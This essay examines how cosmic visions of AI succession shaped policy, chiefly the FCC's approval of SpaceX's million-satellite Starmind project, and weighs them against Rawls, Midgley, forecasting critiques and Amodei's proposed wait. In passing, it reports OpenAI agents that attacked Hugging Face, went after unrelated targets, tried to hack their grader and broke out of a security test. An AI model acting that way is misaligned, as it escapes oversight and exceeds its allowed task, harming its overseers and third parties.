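Carr's sympathies were also clear long before the decision. On 11 March, five days after Amazon filed its petition, he wrote on X that Amazon should worry about its own late satellites instead of "filing petitions against companies that are putting thousands of satellites in orbit". SpaceX quoted the post in its reply. In a July press release, the FCC (2026) quoted him describing a "Space Race 2.0" that America had to win. Mondaq's *Ground Control To Major Reform* (2026), a legal analysis of that month's new rules, describes the agency's maxim as "get to yes". Musk is a major Republican donor, and critics may suspect favouritism, but Carr's statements are evidence only of what he wanted, not of whether donations influenced him.

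The Commission adopted SpaceX's language about its cosmic aim, though apparently not as a legal reason. In February, it attributed the talk of harnessing the Sun's full power to SpaceX, the applicant. In November, it stated in its own announcement that the satellites would bring humans closer to harnessing "the full power of the sun".

The vision may have had more influence on what SpaceX requested. In March, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) listed two other applications for orbital data centres, one for 88,000 satellites from the start-up Starcloud and one for 51,000 from Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin. SpaceX asked for more than seven times their combined total. Musk's wish to climb the Kardashev scale could explain the size of the request, but so could the sale of SpaceX shares that followed in June, because investors may pay more for a company with enormous plans. The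 public record doesn't show which mattered more.

### Benefits inside the law, harms outside it

The Commission refused to consider several objections because they fell outside its authority. These included pollution, the effect of waste heat on telescopes, whether the satellites could cool themselves and whether they could make money. On the environmental objections, it also relied on the view that the law doesn't cover activities in space, and it left rocket launches to the Federal Aviation Administration. SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026) reports that the Commission had voted to exempt satellite licensing in general about eight weeks before it approved Starmind. SpaceX had filed comments supporting the exemption, but the Commission had proposed it itself in 2025 and might have adopted it anyway.

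Regulators shouldn't invent powers for themselves. If the Commission could reject a satellite because it disliked the business plan, it could reject almost anything. If Starmind turns out to be unprofitable, SpaceX's shareholders will bear most of the cost, and the deadlines will eventually end the licence.

The Commission excluded harms that weren't about radio, but it credited SpaceX's project with benefits that weren't either, such as American leadership in AI. Those benefits depend on the satellites working, which the Commission didn't judge. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and a critic of Silicon Valley's plans for space, told the Associated Press that the million satellites were "a fantasy" and wouldn't happen. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had warned in April that heat and collisions were significant challenges for orbital data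 centres.

The American Astronomical Society urged the Commission to protect astronomy "in the absence of another licensing agency that can take these concerns into account", in a statement that Marcia Smith quotes in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). According to IBTimes UK, the Commission accepted SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation as enough to address concerns about visible light. The society was concerned that the licence does not formally require this coordination.

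The leadership argument is also weaker than the Commission needed. China put a computing satellite into orbit in September, Tom's Hardware reports, but the competing projects are at an early stage. Google's test satellite, launched in October, has 1,000 watts of solar power, less than a hundredth of what the computers on one Starmind satellite would use. Competition is a reason to let American companies experiment soon, but they don't need a million satellites or an exemption from environmental review to do that.

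The decision could also concentrate power in one company. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026), citing The Independent, reports that Musk already controls two-thirds of active satellites. If SpaceX completed Starmind and nobody else expanded, he would control more than 99%. Verdon and Buterin both fear a similar concentration of power in AI.

A more ordinary political motive for moving data centres into space is that many Americans don't want to live near one. In November's midterm elections, voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. Satellites have no neighbours, although they do pass over people's homes.

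### Andreessen's manifesto and the lobbying since

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is one of the largest investors in technology start-ups, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He wrote that people should put intelligence and energy into a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He wanted at least 50 billion people on Earth and many more on other planets. He also called preventable deaths caused by slowing AI "a form of murder".

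The manifesto listed existential risk among the ideas it opposed. Two months later, Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz announced that the firm would support political candidates who favoured an optimistic future built on technology and oppose those who wanted to "choke off" important technologies. The firm then campaigned against a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law based on model size could give the public a false sense of security. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group that started with more than $100 million to spend on elections.

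The money and the campaigning are documented, but it is much harder to show that a cosmic vision persuaded any official. Leading the Future talks about jobs, competition with China and the burden of different rules in every state, and Newsom gave reasons for his veto that were unrelated to any cosmic vision. The manifesto may explain why Andreessen cares so much, but as an investor in AI start-ups he would have good financial reasons to do the same lobbying without it.

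Andreessen's firm has also had direct access to the White House, where Sriram Krishnan, a former partner, became a senior adviser on AI policy in 2025. People from Andreessen's circle could therefore put their case to the president's staff, but the appointment doesn't show which arguments they used.

President Trump titled his executive order of 29 September 2026 "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Eight weeks later, when announcing the Starmind licence, Carr said that "America is leading the world into the era of super intelligence" and credited Trump. Carr appears to have taken the phrase from the order.

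The title does not imply support for AI succession, because a government can want superintelligence for its economy, its army or its scientists and assume that people will stay in charge. Dividing history into eras does recall Kurzweil's six epochs, but politicians also spoke of an atomic age without wanting humanity to be replaced. The assumption of continued human control may be wrong. Musk, whose company received the licence, had said four months earlier that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years.

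Some supporters of rapid AI development have objected to visions of AI replacing humanity. In October 2026 Dean Ball challenged Andreessen over Musk's talk of a successor species. Ball can't easily be dismissed as an opponent of technology, because he worked in the Trump White House in 2025 and helped draft its AI Action Plan, which called for less regulation and faster construction of data centres. His challenge also calls into question the manifesto's claim that technology and markets are pro-human, since anyone who believes this has a reason to say whether it still holds if the technology replaces humans.

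### Politicians and a pope respond

Politicians have also attacked these visions. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a conference of conservatives in September 2025 that transhumanism was incompatible with American ideals. Later that month, he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced AI systems to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

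Cosmic claims clearly influenced Hawley's speech, in which he named transhumanism as an enemy, but their influence on the bill is not documented. The bill deals with dangers such as AI escaping human control, and a senator could support it without having heard of transhumanism. Blumenthal had been holding hearings on AI's risks since 2023. Attacking transhumanists may win support for regulation from religious conservatives. It can also mislead them about the source of the danger, because an AI company with no interest in transforming humanity could still lose control of its product.

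In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. It confronts the ambition to surpass the human, so it challenges the value judgement in cosmic visions more directly than a law on testing does. In October he told a group of AI scientists that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, and that the world now needs institutions to put such principles into practice.

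An encyclical has no legal force, and it would be difficult to trace a particular law to this one. The pope's warning about responsibility is persuasive for today's systems, since a company could blame its AI for harm that the company caused. But it is less persuasive for a future AI that can suffer, because rights don't have to shift responsibility. Children have rights without adult responsibilities, and their parents remain responsible for what they themselves do.

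The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded to the forecast on 30 November 2026, five days after the Starmind approval, by calling on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world might be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks.

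Burnham's stated reason was self-improving AI, which worries many people who have no view about humanity's place in the cosmos, so it would be speculation to say that Musk's bootloader post provoked him. But his principle that humans must *always* keep control does conflict with Musk's vision. It forbids handing control even to an AI that has proved wise and kind for centuries, so it also rules out Faggella's worthy successor and the voluntary handover in *AI 2040*, which shares Burnham's aim of avoiding a catastrophe.

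Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, so the call is not yet binding. The United States is also a G20 member, and its government would have to decide whether a promise of permanent human control is compatible with the era it has announced.

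## Whether AI policy should rest on cosmic claims

When the FCC announced the Starmind licence, it said that the satellites would process data for people on Earth. It added that the project "más fundamentalmente" (more fundamentally) promises to bring the human race closer to a Kardashev II civilisation, according to the Spanish version of the announcement in ABC Color's *EEUU autoriza a SpaceX a lanzar un millón de satélites* (2026). The FCC also cited demand for computing and American leadership, so the licence didn't need the cosmic reason. But if an agency calls a cosmic aim more fundamental than its practical ones, people can fairly ask whether such aims belong in government decisions.

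### Forecasts that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to use records of similar cases, as car insurers do with drivers. Another is to calculate the probability from a theory, as physicists sometimes can. A forecaster who can do neither has to rely on judgement, and needs a good track record to be trusted.

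Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining records with theory. They have observed thousands of small impacts, they know roughly how much rarer larger ones are, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody can do this for AI, so forecasters guess, and their guesses vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median for specialist forecasters was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

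Track records can't show who is right about very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Under the usual logarithmic scoring rule, the average difference between their scores is proportional to ε², where ε is the 1% floor. Luck affects the scores far more, so the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows as 1/ε⁴, which is about a hundred million here. Someone could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold for a whole career without their track record revealing the error.

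Cosmic forecasts have even less support. Astronomers have never observed a civilisation handing over to machines, so there are no past cases to count. Thermodynamics doesn't predict that it will happen, and nobody has a track record of forecasting events centuries ahead.

Narayanan and Kapoor go on to reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable default for making laws but doesn't make AI any safer.

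Officials also don't need an exact probability to act. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that there is little evidence about catastrophic risks from AI, and recommends other tools for handling the uncertainty. One familiar tool is to ask how large a risk would have to be to justify a precaution. A town that could protect $100 million of property with a $1 million flood wall needs to know only whether the chance of a flood is above 1%. If its engineers' estimates range from 3% to 30%, the town should build the wall despite their disagreement.

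Another reader of the essay pointed out that a probability of doom doesn't show how much any particular policy would change it, a problem this tool doesn't solve. For asteroids, scientists can estimate the risk if people do nothing, but AI poses no risk unless people build it, and companies try to make it controllable anyway because customers want that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how people build it.

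In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI would transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They preferred to make society more resilient rather than restrict who can build AI. The events of 2026 challenge part of this argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how AI began to advance much faster that summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. Hospitals and law firms may still take years to change, but an AI company can start using its own new model as soon as training finishes, so slow adoption is least likely to hold back AI research.

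There is also more evidence about losing control of AI than there was in 2024. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer, they went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. Incidents like the Hugging Face attack make near-term warnings easier to assess, but they provide no information about whether machines will fill the galaxy.

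### Whose purpose?

Even a well-supported cosmic claim might be the wrong kind of reason for a government to use. The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free people will always disagree about religion and the purpose of life, even when all of them are reasonable. He thought that when they use the state's power on the most basic political questions, they should offer reasons that others could accept as free and equal citizens. By that standard, a government could justify a policy by saying that it will prevent floods, but not by saying that humanity exists to launch superintelligence, because a citizen can reasonably reject that claim even if it is true.

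The public also has to be able to follow the reasons for AI policy. In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, complained that AI leaders behave like "a priesthood speaking Latin", according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'*. He was attacking technical jargon, but a term like "Kardashev II" is about as hard to follow.

Rawls let people bring their deepest beliefs into politics as long as they also gave public reasons in due course, which the FCC did. He applied his principle mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice, so citizens could vote on museums, the arts or national parks according to their own values. By that standard, a country may spend money on space exploration simply because its people find it inspiring.

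Handing power to an AI successor is a different matter because it would determine who governs, which is among the most basic constitutional questions. A government that did this because it believed AI was the next stage of cosmic evolution would be imposing one contested philosophy on everyone, including people who reject it.

Defenders of the cosmic view can reply that no policy is neutral, since a government that forbids AI successors also takes a position on humanity's future. That is true of a ban based on the sacredness of the human form, which would also fail Rawls's test. But a ban can have other grounds. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's reason, that people must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Anyone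 who wants to keep governing themselves can accept this reason, whatever they believe about the purpose of the universe.

A better reply is that future generations can't vote, so someone has to speak for them. Rawls agreed, and thought each generation owes the next enough to establish and maintain just institutions. Once those institutions are secure, he said, people needn't keep saving more. His principle gives governments a public reason to prevent extinction or a permanent dictatorship, but no duty to surround the stars with computers.

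### Distraction and power

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for the ideologies they see behind the race to build advanced AI. Their 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL bundle", lists transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists share the transhumanists' hope for technology that transforms minds or carries them into space. Rationalists try to think more clearly, and effective altruists look for ways to do the most good.

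Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both help a few companies gain money and power and avoid responsibility for the harm they do now, such as exploiting workers and spreading biased systems.

Critics who trace transhumanism and related movements to eugenics are partly right about the history. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But the origin of an idea doesn't show whether it is true. Scientists who despise eugenics still use the statistical methods of Ronald Fisher, who was a eugenicist. The history is a reason to check whether these movements assume that some kinds of people matter less.

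The paper's engineering argument is stronger. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it has to carry. A machine meant to do anything for anyone, anywhere, has no specification to test it against, so Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with defined tasks. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test, supports their argument. But the argument is about general-purpose AI, and it would be equally strong if nobody at OpenAI held a cosmic vision of AI.

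The astrophysicist Adam Becker, who called Starmind a fantasy, criticizes a broader ideology of technological salvation in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He says it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, promises endless growth, which suits investors, and offers an escape from ordinary limits, even death. Becker thinks the promised futures are mostly impossible or undesirable. Mars, for example, has poisonous soil and too little air to protect anyone from radiation. He also objects that a billionaire who believes he is saving trillions of future people can dismiss almost any complaint from people alive today.

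A less exotic story can have the same effect. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that talk of AI's "inevitability" has persuaded Americans to subsidise a few firms that are becoming too big to fail. Seven technology companies came to make up more than 30% of the S&P 500, so a collapse in AI would hurt anyone with a pension. Public money for data centres ties the country more closely to the same companies. The institute thinks the industry chose to pursue ever-larger models when it had an alternative, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek showed this by building a competitive model with far less computing power.

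This account doesn't involve cosmic visions, which is a problem for critics who blame them. In a statement quoted in Mathur's *Data centres in space?*, FCC chairman Brendan Carr called data centres "essential to sustaining America's leadership in SI" (superintelligence). National rivalry can justify subsidies and exemptions without any appeal to the Kardashev scale. If every official stopped making cosmic claims, SpaceX would still have much the same lobbying power.

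The charge of distraction is easier to test. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They urge researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people actually build and use AI. That is good advice, but they searched for papers in September 2024, so they missed everything researchers learnt from the incidents of 2026. The review also doesn't show that concern about extinction crowds out concern about other harms.

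The best evidence suggests that warnings about existential risk don't distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI's existential risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The result may not carry over to legislators, who have limited time to divide among issues. But many safeguards address both kinds of risk. An outside evaluator with access to a company's models can look for discrimination as well as for signs that an AI is deceiving its developers.

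Critics also tend to group together people who disagree with each other. Bareis and colleagues write that Peter Thiel's and Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen opposed the idea of existential risk, as well as the California safety bill that their review presents as a product of that idea. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

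Gebru and Torres can answer that people who fear superintelligence and people who welcome it both assume that it is coming and will determine the future. That shared premise makes the acronym TESCREAL useful to historians, but it is a poor guide for legislators because some of the people it covers want to stop AI development and others want to speed it up.

### Religion in the form of science

The British philosopher Mary Midgley criticised cosmic visions in *Evolution as a Religion* (1985), where she described the "escalator fallacy", the belief that evolution carries life steadily upwards towards some higher being. Darwin's theory describes a branching bush, on which today's bacteria are no less evolved than people. Evolution can also remove abilities. Tapeworms descend from animals that had a gut, and lost it because they live in the guts of other animals.

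*Science as Salvation* (1992) criticized physicists and other scientists who wrote about the far future. Midgley discussed Bernal's vision of bodiless successors to humanity and a 1986 book in which John Barrow and Frank Tipler imagined life eventually controlling all matter in the universe. She noticed that such prophecies often come at the end of serious scientific books, where the writers have gone beyond their evidence. In her view, the prophecies meet religious needs for meaning and some form of immortality while relying on the authority of science.

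Midgley thought people needed large imaginative pictures of the world, and she did not want to abolish religion. She wanted people to recognise these pictures as imaginative and argue about them openly. The Starmind case shows why this matters in government. No official would justify a licence by saying it would bring humanity closer to Teilhard's Omega Point. But when the FCC (2026) quoted SpaceX's Kardashev phrase, it could cite an astronomer's paper, although Kardashev never claimed in that paper that anyone ought to climb his scale.

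Defenders can fairly reply that technology has a clearer direction than biology, since computers have become billions of times more powerful. Sutton also states his premises, so others can attack them one by one. Midgley's criticism applies to such writers only when they treat "more capable" as if it meant "higher". A thief who learns to pick better locks becomes more capable, but that doesn't make him higher in Midgley's sense.

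### One premise, several policies

Even if what people do about AI this century will shape the future of intelligence in the universe, that premise seems useless to a legislator who has to choose a policy, because it is compatible with very different ones. Verdon concludes that people should accelerate AI. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that they should accept long delays for a little more safety, and *AI 2040* proposes postponing superintelligence and then handing over power carefully.

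Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote in 2024 that he took existential risk from AI seriously *because* of his philosophical sympathy for e/acc. He accepts much of its physics, and regards accelerationists and people who predict doom as "two sides of the same coin", since both expect an intelligence explosion that could end humanity's time in charge. But he doesn't think physics provides a goal. He points out that if an AI rearranged the solar system into an intricate crystal, someone would still have to say what the crystal was good for.

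Hammond compares the arrival of advanced AI to water freezing. Ice forms first in a few places and then spreads, without any molecule directing it. He expects AI to spread the same way, through many local decisions that together move society into a new state that no one intended, perhaps one with no place for humans as they are now. Farming did something similar to hunter-gatherers. But the laws of physics may allow many such states, some much better for people than others. So even someone who thinks the transition is unavoidable has a reason to try to influence where it ends. Hammond uses the physics considerably better than Verdon does, because he doesn't rely on thermodynamics to choose between the outcomes.

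One premise often supports several policies. "Smoking kills" is compatible with a ban, a tax or a poster campaign, and people choose between them by finding out what works. The cosmic premise concerns how much is at stake, but the choice of policy depends on other facts, such as how quickly safety research reduces the risk and whether a rival would use a delay to get ahead.

With stakes this large, however, a policy choice can depend on facts that nobody could ever establish. Suppose a minor regulation changes the chance of human survival by one in a trillion, in an unknown direction. For the 8.3 billion people now alive, that means less than a hundredth of a life gained or lost in expectation, so a regulator can ignore it and look at the ordinary costs and benefits. If 10²³ future lives are at stake, the same change is worth 100 billion lives, and the regulation is either enormously good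 or enormously bad. A lobbyist could then justify anything by inventing a plausible story about the direction of the effect. Cosmic stakes are most useful as a reason to investigate large risks, but it is dangerous to settle small questions with them.

### The case for looking far ahead

Governments already make some decisions with a very long view. The US Environmental Protection Agency set radiation limits covering the next million years for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The waste would remain dangerous, and anyone living nearby would want drinking water free of it, so the agency didn't need a theory of humanity's destiny to justify the limits.

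Ignoring the distant future can also be an extreme choice. Economists commonly discount future costs by a fixed percentage a year. At 3%, a harm 200 years away counts for about 1/369 as much as the same harm today, so a regulator using that rate would accept 368 deaths then to prevent one now. Some discounting makes sense for money, since people can invest it, but discounting lives is much harder to defend.

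The strongest reason to think about the far future now is that some early decisions may be hard to reverse. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025) that AI could compress many decades of technological progress into a few years. They expect this to force decisions on questions that institutions have barely considered, such as the rights of digital minds and who controls resources in space. Leaving such questions to wiser AI advisers later won't work if someone has already settled them by force or by acting first.

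Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. A company or country that learnt to collect much of the rest could have more energy than everyone else combined, and its rivals might never catch up. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it wasn't written with self-replicating machines in mind. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own whatever resources they extract there. Countries would find it easier to agree on clearer rules while nobody knows who will win.

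This argument is speculative, and early rules can entrench mistakes too. An agreement that today's spacefaring powers wrote in 2027 might mainly protect those powers. That risk is a reason to write rules that expire or that later governments can reopen, rather than to wait, because waiting favours whoever moves first.

The Starmind licence involves a modest version of the same problem. According to IBTimes UK, the licence lasts 15 years from the time SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working. But dead satellites at the higher altitudes could stay in orbit for centuries. The long view therefore gives the FCC a good reason to be strict about debris, although SpaceX, the company with the cosmic vision, asked for leniency.

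### Taking the cosmic premise away

Officials can test whether a policy depends on a cosmic claim by removing the claim and checking whether the interests of people now alive still justify the policy. If they do, officials can leave the claim out; otherwise, they need to defend it against all of the objections above.

The test is too strict for some decisions. Nobody alive today will benefit if a nuclear waste store stays sealed for 10,000 years. But its supporters can appeal to the safety of ordinary people in the future, without making claims about humanity's purpose or how many galaxies it should settle. A policy that fails the test should therefore get closer scrutiny, but shouldn't be rejected automatically.

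SpaceX has already made most of the case for Starmind without the cosmic premise. In its March reply to critics, SpaceX (2026) relied on growing demand for AI, abundant solar energy and a smaller environmental impact than building on the ground. These all concern people alive today, and they are good reasons to let the company find out whether orbital data centres work.

They are much weaker reasons to authorise a million satellites at once. The first 100,000, due by 2035, would provide about 12 gigawatts of computing, a quarter of what all the world's data centres used on average in 2024. The FCC could have licensed those and decided about the rest after seeing how the first ones affected the atmosphere, the night sky and other satellites. AI users would have lost nothing in the meantime. SpaceX's record also suggests there was no hurry. IBTimes UK reports that the company once sought approval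 for 42,000 Starlink satellites and had just over 11,000 in space when the FCC approved Starmind.

SpaceX could answer that investors won't pay for enormous factories and rockets without permission for an enormous constellation. That is a legitimate commercial argument, and the FCC did withhold permission for orbits above 600 kilometres. But *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (Conley, 2026) quotes one campaigner's warning about pollution, debris and harm to wildlife, which people now alive also have an interest in avoiding. Without the Kardashev scale, there is still a case for a trial, but only a weak one for approving the full million satellites before it.

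Amodei instead suggests that when a company develops a much more capable model, it should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. The company could still sell the model to hospitals or use it to look for new medicines, as long as it met the other safety rules.

Amodei hardly mentions the far future when giving his reasons. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also wants time for safety research and public debate. He weighs these reasons against the diseases that AI might cure, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

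Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain.

The flood-wall method gives a rough test of whether these delays would save lives overall. The test assumes, very generously to the opponents of waiting, that superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 62 million people die every year, so a five-month delay would lead to about 26 million deaths, or 0.3% of the people now alive. The delay would still save lives overall if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.3 percentage points, or about one in 320. For a two-month delay,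 the figure is one in 800.

A different way of counting makes the wait look harder to justify. If people have an average of 40 years left, as Bostrom assumed, and one in 40 died each year, a five-month delay would need to lower the risk by about one percentage point. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, and 18 months would cut the risk from 10% to 5% at a steady rate, five months would cut it by 1.4 points, enough to justify the wait under either way of counting. If the risk is one in a million, the wait saves almost nobody from extinction, and its supporters have to argue that it would prevent enough damage from cyberattacks and other smaller disasters.

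The case for waiting 60 to 90 days depends on the existential risk being more than negligible, but not on counting trillions of future people. Narayanan and Kapoor could still object, because they want policies that help even if that risk is tiny. A short wait comes closer to that standard than a long pause. The wait's worst effect on people now alive might be to let a less careful rival catch up. Amodei takes that danger seriously and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

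Lifland considers the wait helpful but far too short. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States would probably need a deal with China because its lead isn't nearly that long. The cosmic premise starts to matter when the delay is this long. On the same assumptions about risk, Bostrom's arguments supported a delay of months if only people now alive count, but more than a century if future people count too.

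No government has proposed waiting a century for the sake of people around other stars. The closest proposal in American politics is the permanent ban that Casar and Sanders want. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could say that the ban would deprive them of hundreds of years of life. Casar would have to answer that staying in control is worth that loss, and voters can judge this without deciding what the universe is for.
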